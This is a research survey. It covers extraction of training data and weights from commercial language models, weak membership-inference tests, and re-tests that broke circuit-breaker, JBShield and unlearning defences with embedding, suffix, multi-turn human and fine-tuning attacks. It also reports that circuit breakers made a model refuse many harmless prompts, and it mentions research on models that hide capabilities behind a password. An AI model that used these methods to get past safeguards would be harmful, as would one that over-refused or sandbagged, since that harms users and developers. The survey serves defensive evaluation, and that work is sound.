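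ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal almost none of its training data. When the researchers asked the model they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to copy a few random tokens and continue, only 0.02% of its output was memorised. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model that continues text instead of holding a conversation.

They then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it broke off and produced unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but it included training data at about 150 times the earlier rate. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained personal information, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, that also appeared in their web collection.

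Nasr and colleagues estimated that they could extract about a gigabyte of ChatGPT's training text with a bigger budget. The estimate assumes that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as that of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model from which they had generated far more text. Their statistical lower bound was much smaller, at 1.5 million 50-token sequences, but the same estimator had greatly undercounted GPT-Neo's memorisation when it had too little data.

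The attack worked only with words that form a single token, and nobody knows exactly why. One possibility is that a repeated token acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model ignores what came before and starts a new text. In the open model LLaMA 7B, the internal representations of repeated tokens became similar to the marker's, but LLaMA did not then produce training data. The attack also failed on the other commercial models the team tried.

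### What alignment training hid

Nasr and colleagues tested how alignment training had affected the memorised text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had produced all of them under attack, while the Instruct model completed 75%.

Both models therefore still stored the passages, and alignment training had mostly made the chat model less likely to produce them in response to ordinary prompts. The comparison is indirect because OpenAI had not released the base model, the version from before alignment training. The Instruct model had also gone through some alignment training, but it behaves much more like a base model than ChatGPT does.

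ChatGPT was the least private model in the study, but a tester who applied the best existing memorisation tests to it alone would have concluded that it was unusually private. In a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team wrote that a hundred million people used ChatGPT every week and that, as far as they knew, nobody had noticed the leak. A few users had come across the odd behaviour in August 2023 but had not realised that the text was training data.

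The team recommended testing the base model, the aligned model and the complete product. Testing the base model shows what could leak, but not whether the product leaks it. Outside researchers usually can't test the base model of a commercial system, so companies would have to run those tests themselves or give others access.

The blog post also distinguishes an exploit from the vulnerability behind it. OpenAI could stop this exploit by filtering out requests to repeat a word many times. The filter would not fix the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised its training data and can be made to depart from its chat behaviour. Another exploit might still take advantage of it.

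The researchers followed coordinated disclosure, the computer-security practice of privately telling a company about a flaw and giving it time to respond before publishing. Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, and the team recognised the training data on 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the customary 90 days, and published on 28 November.

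### Recovering a model's last layer

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. Earlier attacks copied small networks almost exactly, but they relied on features that language models lack, such as inputs an attacker can change by tiny amounts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead worked backwards from the model's output and recovered the last layer. One of the fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, whose models they attacked.

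For a prompt $p$, the earlier layers of a language model compute a hidden vector $g(p)$, a list of $h$ numbers. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with $h$ columns and one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives each token a score, or logit:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the hidden vector's length $h$. In the smallest LLaMA model, for instance, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is 4,096.

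Suppose an attacker collects the scores for $n$ prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $H$ is the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, then

$$Q = WH$$

Each column of $Q$ is a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, so the rank of $Q$ (its number of linearly independent columns) can't exceed $h$, however many prompts the attacker tries. If $W$ and $H$ both have rank $h$, which is very likely once $n$ is larger than $h$, then the rank of $Q$ is exactly $h$.

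A toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions shows how this works. With three prompts, the matrices might be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\-1&2&3\\4&7&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker sees only $Q$. Each column has five entries, but the third column is the second minus the first, and the scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two columns.

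With thousands of columns, the attacker can't spot this by eye, so a program computes the singular value decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how far the columns of $Q$ extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the toy case they are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Two are non-zero, so the hidden dimension is two. With a real model, rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between successive values. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the drop came after 2,047 values.

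The attacker can also use the decomposition to recover the last layer, $W$, up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$, because the columns of $U\Sigma$ with non-zero singular values equal $WG$. In the toy case, the first two columns of $Q$ likewise equal $W$ multiplied by the first two columns of $H$. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable, because a model with a different last layer and correspondingly different hidden vectors can give exactly the same scores.

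Commercial systems did not show customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. By adding a large bias $B$ to four tokens at a time, an attacker could push them into the top five next to a reference token $R$. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log probabilities that come back, then

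$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The softmax function subtracts the same quantity from every score, so that quantity cancels out and the attacker learns only each score's difference from the reference score. These differences are enough, because subtracting the reference score from each column of $Q$ has the same effect as subtracting one row of $W$ from all the others, so the rank still can't exceed $h$.

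Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
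| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. According to one sentence in the paper, the last-layer attack also succeeded on all five models, but the detailed results list it as not carried out on three of them, to protect the weights. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer differed from the real one by less than 0.0007 on average, after the researchers corrected for the unknown factor $G$.

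The hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret. But the attack recovers nothing from the earlier layers, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it, because the argument about rank does not hold for the non-linear steps in those layers. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They had shown that an outsider could get exact parameters from a deployed language model, but they left open whether this threatened companies more than the existing practice of training an imitation on a model's answers. The paper won a best paper award at ICML in 2024, according to the TWIML AI podcast interview *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*.

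The team described the disclosure in a blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They notified the affected companies in December and waited 90 days. Google then changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI had approved the attacks on its models. The researchers agreed to withhold the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models and deleted the data they had collected.

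Both companies restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but still possible, because an attacker can work out the scores by adjusting the bias until a different token comes out on top. Anthropic had never let customers set a bias, so its models were not vulnerable. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping quiet would probably not have kept it secret for long.

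### Extraction since 2025

Newer commercial models have also memorised long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from all four models it tested. The longest continuous passage was 9,070 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for Grok 3 and 821 for GPT-4.1. The amount recovered varied greatly with the book and the model, from 97.5% of one book with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though not as a clean copy, to only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* with Grok 3. This attack targeted particular books, whereas Nasr and colleagues had collected whatever ChatGPT happened to produce.

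Further training can also make a model reproduce memorised text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) includes excerpts from *New York Times* articles that ChatGPT produced after researchers fine-tuned it on other data to weaken its alignment. The articles were not in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned them earlier. This supports the 2023 conclusion that alignment training had hidden memorised text without removing it.

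Extracting training data verbatim from aligned open models is still difficult. In *Retracing the Past* (2025), existing attacks succeeded in at most about 1.4% of cases, and a new method that included fine-tuning succeeded in 2.8% to 6.0%. When the researchers accepted a few mismatched tokens, the new method's success rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 rose to between 17% and 19%.

The choice of matching rule mattered even more in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). Researchers prompted open models with the formatting markers that developers introduce during alignment training, and the models reproduced examples from that training. A measure of similarity in meaning found more than ten times as many of these examples as exact matching did. But a model might write something similar to a training example without having memorised it, so the higher count is less certain.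 Success is hard to define in other attacks on language models too. The attacker must control the formatting markers, so the method works only on open models.

Researchers have made less progress on extracting weights. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) studies the second-to-last layer. If that layer passes information through a narrow non-linear step, the hidden vectors lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the singular values indicate, and measuring the surface reveals how narrow the step is.

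### Faulty tests of privacy attacks and defences

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training set. Nasr and colleagues used it to pick out memorised text from ChatGPT's output without a collection of web text to compare it with. Others use it to look for copyrighted works in training data, to check whether a model was trained on the answers to a test, or to check whether a developer has removed data from a model.

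To evaluate a membership inference attack soundly, researchers train a model on a random part of a dataset and ask the attacker to distinguish the examples in that part, the members, from the rest. They can't do this with a model that a company has already trained on undisclosed data, so many instead collected texts that were probably in the training data and similar texts that could not have been, often because they were newer. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that the two groups differed in ways that had nothing to do with the model. On eight published datasets, they beat the best reported attack with "blind" methods that never queried a model.

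In the WikiMIA dataset, for example, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. Das and colleagues identified 52.3% at the same error rate by checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in the text identified 94.7%.

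Attempts to match the groups more carefully left other clues. One dataset of Project Gutenberg books included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the members had been added to the website earlier than the non-members, and the site had since changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Using such clues, a blind method identified 55.1% of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of the non-members. The best published attack identified 18.8%. Without the prefaces, the blind method identified 16.6%, slightly less than the published attack but far more than the 1% expected from guessing.

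On some of the other datasets the blind methods won by only a fraction of a percentage point, but the size of the margin matters little, because a method that ignores the model should do no better than chance on a fair dataset. The result means that these datasets can't be used to tell whether the published attacks detect anything. On two of the eight datasets, the best published attack came from a 2022 paper by Carlini, Nasr, Tramèr and others, so Tramèr was also correcting the evidence for an attack he had helped to develop. The 2023 findings about ChatGPT don't have this problem, because they rest on exact matches with text from the web. Das and colleagues recommended testing membership inference only on models whose developers had set aside a random part of the data, such as those trained on the Pile, a public dataset.

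Researchers also use membership inference to test privacy defences, which are methods of training a model so that it reveals less about its data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, found that these tests usually report an average over the whole dataset, which can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. They illustrated this with a "defence" that announces whether one person's record is in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, but on a dataset of 50,000 records the defence raises an attacker's overall detection rate by at most 0.002 percentage points above guessing, so it would easily pass the usual test.

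Aerni and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure the risk for each picture separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified a training picture 4% of the time on average, but 99.9% of the time for the most vulnerable picture. Mislabelled pictures and unusual ones, such as a boat on land, were most at risk. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and others had introduced the practice of reporting detection at a low false-positive rate to correct an older measure based on average accuracy, but Aerni and colleagues showed that the newer measure still averaged over people.

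Since training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, the researchers proposed training 64 models and adding 500 canaries to the training data, examples chosen to be as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real ones. They tested five defences this way, adapting the attack and the canaries to each, and measured leakage between two and more than fifty times higher than the usual test did. The attack detected 72.2% of the canaries in the defence that had looked most private, which trains its final model only on synthetic pictures. Another defence, HAMP, randomises the confidence that the model reports, much as gradient masking hides a classifier's gradient. An attack that used only the predicted labels detected almost three times as many members of the training set as the standard attack.

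Papers on privacy defences had also compared them with weak versions of DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. With enough noise, DP-SGD provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an attacker can learn about any one example, but the noise also makes the model less accurate. None of the five defences had been compared with a version that exceeded 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise until accuracy reached 91%. The mathematical guarantee is meaningless at that level, yet every defence with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepted this argument and recommended differential privacy, tuned for practical accuracy, as a reasonable defence.

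All these experiments used CIFAR-10. Two of the five defences reached 92% to 93% accuracy, slightly higher than the best DP-SGD model. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable protection either. They suggested that no defence may be able to give reasonable protection at that accuracy, because a classifier might have to memorise rare training pictures to recognise similar ones later.

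## Circuit breakers and the re-tests of their robustness claim

Alignment training had made ChatGPT less likely to repeat its training data, but the data was still in the model. Refusal training has a similar weakness, because the model can still write the harmful answer and a jailbreak can get it to do so. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to fix this by changing what happens inside the model when it starts to write harmful text.

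These defenders knew the attacks well. Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson had helped create GCG, the 2023 suffix attack, and Maksym Andriushchenko had broken the adversarially trained model R2D2 two months earlier. Nine of the ten authors were affiliated with Gray Swan AI, an AI-security company that had a proprietary model with circuit breakers, Cygnet.

### Two loss terms

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a vector. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model so that these vectors changed for harmful text and stayed the same for everything else. They kept the original model for comparison.

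Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text $x$ and $r'(x)$ the new model's. The first loss term, the rerouting loss, applies to a set of harmful texts $x_s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\left(r(x_s),\, r'(x_s)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the original vector is (3, 4). At the start of training the new model's vector is the same, so the loss is 1. If training turns it to (4, 3), the loss falls only to 0.96, but at (4, −3) the two vectors are perpendicular and the loss is zero. Turning the vector further doesn't lower the loss, because ReLU turns negative values into zero. Once the vectors are perpendicular, the later layers no longer receive the information they need to continue the harmful text, and the model refuses or produces gibberish.

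The second term, the retain loss, applies to a set of texts $x_r$ that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \left\| r(x_r) - r'(x_r) \right\|_2$$

This is the distance between the old and new vectors, so any change at all raises the loss. Without this term, training could reduce the rerouting loss by scrambling the model's representations of everything. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

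$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both terms.

Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some of the harmful texts and kept only the answers. A model such as Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so including a request might put it in a refusing state instead of a harmful one, even when a harmful answer follows.

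Zou and colleagues argued that this approach would work against attacks nobody had yet thought of, because any input that produces harmful text has to lead the model through its representations of such text. A developer would only have to cover the kinds of harmful output, which are easier to list than the countless inputs an attacker could choose. But when the researchers trained models on a single category of harm, such as cybercrime, the protection was strongest within that category and carried over unevenly to others.

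### What the paper claimed

Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic" and wrote that it prevented harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". They presented it as a move away from the "cat-and-mouse" pattern of earlier defences.

Their main evidence came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 44.5% to 2.5%. Supplying the start of a harmful answer worked 3.3% of the time, down from 84.9%. Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with other methods, fully resisted every attack except one, which succeeded 7.9% of the time. The two models with circuit breakers alone lost less than 1% on general ability tests, whereas R2D2 had lost much more.

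GCG, the attack used to train R2D2, succeeded slightly less often against R2D2 (7.8%) than against the Mistral model with circuit breakers (11.2%). But PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks for another, succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the model with circuit breakers. This supports the claim that circuit breakers generalise better than training against a single attack.

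### Attacking the embeddings

The strongest attack in the original evaluation worked on embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts tokens before its first layer. An attacker who has the weights can feed in vectors instead of text and adjust them by following the gradient, as with the pixels of an image. Zou and colleagues used this attack to approximate the worst case and reported success rates of 15.7% on the Mistral model and 9.6% on Llama 3.

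Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspiciously low, because an attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed every time. In the original results, the attack had succeeded only 80.4% of the time even on Llama 3 without circuit breakers, which already suggested that it was weak.

The two researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, made three changes. First, they replaced the optimizer, which was very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of the gradient. Second, they started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, because the models had tended to produce the desired opening and then continue with more x's. These two changes required no extra computation and raised the success rates on the two models to 57.2% and 51.7%. Third, they generated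 a reply after every five steps of the attack, producing 20 replies per request, and judged all of them. With all three changes, the success rate reached 100% on both models.

The third change gives the attacker more chances, but a real attacker could also read 20 replies and keep the worst one. Schwinn and Geisler had done no tuning, and they checked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions by hand. The judge was wrong about one of 20 apparent successes and three of 20 apparent failures, so it probably did not exaggerate the result.

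As with the adversarial pictures of 2023, the attack's success does not prove that a text prompt would also work, because the attacker's vectors need not correspond to any tokens. The attack threatens open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can feed in vectors, but customers of a company that accepts only text can't use it.

The attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, including Llama 2's chat model. It refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand this kind of attack, but it can't show whether they are better than ordinary refusal training, because every model failed completely.

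### Attacks with text

In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) attacked the Llama 3 model with text prompts. The model was moderately vulnerable when they had GCG target a reply that opened with words specific to the request, instead of the usual agreeable opening. A newer attack, which uses the model's internal activations to choose the words of a prompt, broke the model easily, even when the prompt had to be fluent. This attack requires access to the weights but produces an ordinary text prompt, so the weakness was not confined to embeddings.

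Thompson and Sklar also questioned whether circuit breakers had left the model as useful as before. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to look suspicious, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In a discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* on the forum LessWrong, one participant roughly reproduced the WildChat figures, so the results differ because of the choice of prompts. The model had become sensitive to certain words, and refused to help a person with Covid who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another participant replied that sensitivity to words could not be the whole explanation, because the model also recognised harmful requests in French and euphemistic ones.

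These refusals matter for interpreting the robustness results because a developer can always make a model harder to jailbreak by making it refuse more. A fair comparison would use models that refuse harmless prompts at the same rate. The WildChat test partly addressed this problem, but few of its prompts are borderline harmful.

### Human red-teamers

The original evaluation had included human-written jailbreaks, none of which worked on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. But those came from a fixed collection, written by people who had never seen the defence. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack it directly, over several turns of conversation.

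The researchers, mostly at the data company Scale AI, used experienced red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and a minority had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They worked through a chat window, without access to the model's weights or output probabilities, and could not write the start of its reply.

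For each of 240 HarmBench requests, one red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to elicit a harmful answer. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second red-teamer started from scratch. A reviewer then checked each apparent success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried, followed by a second review. Finally, GPT-4o classified the answers that the reviewers had approved, and Li and colleagues discarded those it labeled harmless.

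They tested four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B: circuit breakers, Cygnet, LAT and DERTA. LAT trains a model against disturbances of its internal representations, and DERTA teaches it to break off and refuse at any point in an answer. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human red-teamers | Average time of a successful human attack |
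|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 0.0 (original paper) | 0.0 (original paper) | 70.4 | 16.5 minutes |

Automated tests had ranked Cygnet above circuit breakers alone, but people broke Cygnet more often. Li and colleagues did not run automated attacks on Cygnet and may have used a different system prompt from the original paper, so they advised against comparing its figures directly. Cygnet's public chat page ended a conversation once its circuit breaker detected harmful content, and the researchers counted only jailbreaks that succeeded before that point. Counting later ones would have raised the human success rate to 77.5%.

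About 92% of the successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn. One common tactic was to ask a series of questions that each seemed harmless but added up to a harmful request. In a survey afterwards, red-teamers wrote that certain words made the model with circuit breakers lapse into gibberish, and that they could often avoid this by choosing other words. One complained that even general questions about medicine could trigger the gibberish, which fits the OR-Bench result.

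The same people attacked a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge, a process called unlearning. On 43 questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. They found this harder than the HarmBench requests, probably because they lacked expertise in biology.

Li and colleagues warned against comparing the human and automated figures directly. The red-teamers had several turns and could vary the randomness of the model's replies, while some of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights. Human testing also cost orders of magnitude more. Programs could find the strongest attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues cite the human study as evidence that the best attacks on language models often come from people. This makes defences harder to test, because developers can't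 run human attacks automatically each time they change a defence.

### Robustness and the cost of attack

The defenders released code and models and helped Schwinn and Geisler with their evaluation, and Gray Swan gave Li and colleagues permission to attack Cygnet. The defenders' paper also contains two qualifications, both missing from its abstract, that limit what the re-tests refute. It calls the embedding attack "unrealistically strong", and its conclusion restricts the claim to single-turn conversations.

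All three re-tests are evidence against the broad claim in the abstract. Schwinn and Geisler's result does not contradict the narrower claim about single-turn text, and the human study is evidence against it only to the extent that some of the jailbreaks took a single turn. Thompson and Sklar's is the kind of attack the narrower claim covers, but their summary gives no success rate for it. In 2025 a larger team broke circuit breakers again with a reinforcement-learning attack.

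Circuit breakers may still make attacks take more effort, and some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought it more useful to ask whether they do. One objected that Thompson and Sklar had found their alternative opening by trial and error on a single request, and said that forcing an attacker to run GCG four times as often would be a very strong result. One of the two researchers replied that the successful opening was only the fourth they tried. Another participant thought single cases were enough, since a claim of robustness concerns the worst case.

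The evidence on how much harder circuit breakers make an attack is incomplete. They clearly made the existing automated attacks less effective, and they withstood human attackers better than the other three defences. But Li and colleagues did not have the red-teamers attack plain Llama 3, so their study doesn't measure how much extra work circuit breakers caused. The average time of 13.9 minutes covers only successful attempts, each limited to half an hour. For attacks by the public, a participant in the discussion linked to a social-media post as evidence that someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours, but that is too little evidence to estimate the effort required.

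Researchers also still find circuit breakers useful as an obstacle in other experiments. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), researchers tried to recover abilities that a model had learned to hide unless the user gave a password. A fixed change to the model's internal state recovered 99% of the lost performance, but none of it after the researchers added circuit breakers. The results were less clear on another group's circuit-broken model, where the raw score showed a 97% recovery but the text was much less coherent. The paper claims only that circuit breakers stopped the fixed changes the researchers tested, and notes that embedding attacks tailored to each input break them.

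### JBShield and its repair

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a later defence that also relied on internal representations, shows how far testing had changed. It looks for two directions in the model's representations without changing the model's weights. The "toxic concept" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbreaks from the same kind of harmful request asked plainly. JBShield flags a prompt that scores above a threshold on both, then strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal so that the model answers safely. Across five open models and nine attacks, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 61% to 2%.

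Zhang and colleagues had also tested a version of GCG adapted to their defence and reported that it never succeeded on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) of Worcester Polytechnic Institute wrote that the earlier paper did not describe this attack in detail and that the attack's code was not public, so they designed their own.

The first version of their attack mainly targeted the model's refusals and succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield detected nearly every prompt. The second was mainly designed to evade the detector and reached 50% in its best setting, but many of the prompts that got through produced nothing harmful. The final version did both and succeeded on 53.4% of the 88 requests for which the search produced a suffix, or about 47 of the original 100. The rate was 30.7% when JBShield also corrected the model's internal state. Recalibrating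 the detector with more or fewer examples did not solve the problem, because JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both signals, so an attacker has to suppress only one.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, a direction in the model's representations that is closely tied to whether it refuses. RTV measures how closely the representations align with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens of a prompt, which gives 15 numbers, $f(x)$. It compares them with those of ordinary prompts using the Mahalanobis distance:

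$$d(x) = \sqrt{\left(f(x)-\mu\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(f(x)-\mu\right)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for a group of known prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the 15 numbers vary within the group and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more if it is unusual for that group. RTV computes a prompt's distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. RTV can let a plainly harmful request pass because the model's refusal training should deal with it.

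With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield. At 1% it caught 133. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV, assuming full knowledge of its design and thresholds. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They say this is because the attacker's aims conflict, since weakening the refusal moves the 15 numbers away from those of harmless prompts.

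This test is more informative than the one in the JBShield paper, because Derya and Sunar report the attacks' formulas, what the attacker knows and what resources the attack requires. But both attacks on RTV search for suffixes and stop after 600 steps, and most runs reached or came close to that limit, so a longer or more efficient search might do better. RTV also missed 42% of the prompts written by PAIR, which nobody had adapted to RTV, while JBShield missed 23%. The 42% is not an attack success rate, because the model may still refuse some of the prompts that RTV misses. But it does suggest that an attacker who adapted PAIR's fluent prompts to RTV might do better than 7%. Derya and Sunar acknowledge the poor result on PAIR, and that they tested only one model and no embedding attacks.

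## Unlearning and fine-tuning-resistant models under attack

The attacks on circuit breakers succeeded because the models still contained the knowledge needed to produce harmful answers. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge so that jailbreaks cannot elicit it.

This would matter most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and ban users, but it can do neither once people run the model on their own computers. Refusal training helps little, since a few steps of further training, or fine-tuning, remove it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concluded that there were few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. If unlearning really removed the knowledge, an attacker with the weights could restore it only by teaching it to the model again.

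### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions ask for expert knowledge related to hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Successful unlearning should bring a model's accuracy close to that level without lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

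The same paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It uses a "forget set" of texts on the hazardous subject and a "retain set" of texts that the model should handle as before. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the model's internal representation of a token at one chosen layer, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

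Here $u$ is a random vector that stays fixed during training, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pulls the representation of every token in a hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers little usable information. The second term penalises changes to the representations of other text, as the retain loss in circuit breakers does.

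On Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while MMLU fell by only one point. Its developers reported that the modified model withstood GCG and attempts to read the answers from its internal activations, but that fine-tuning on the forget set restored the knowledge. This did not contradict their claim, because they had assumed an attacker with only black-box access.

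### Recovering the knowledge

Fine-tuning on hazardous texts could have taught the model the subject again, so it did not show whether RMU had removed the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) mostly used attacks that could not teach the model this knowledge. The team, from ETH Zurich and Princeton, included Tramèr and Rando. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the unlearned model's weights and to the original model or an equivalent.

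They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. They trained the second with NPO, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, and the third with DPO, a common form of refusal training, so that it would refuse rather than answer correctly on hazardous topics. To keep refusals from hiding knowledge, they scored whichever of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have declined to answer. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in percent. The unprotected model scored 64.4.

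| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Disabling a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimized prefix to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

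Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored about 92% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. By this measure, RMU, the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

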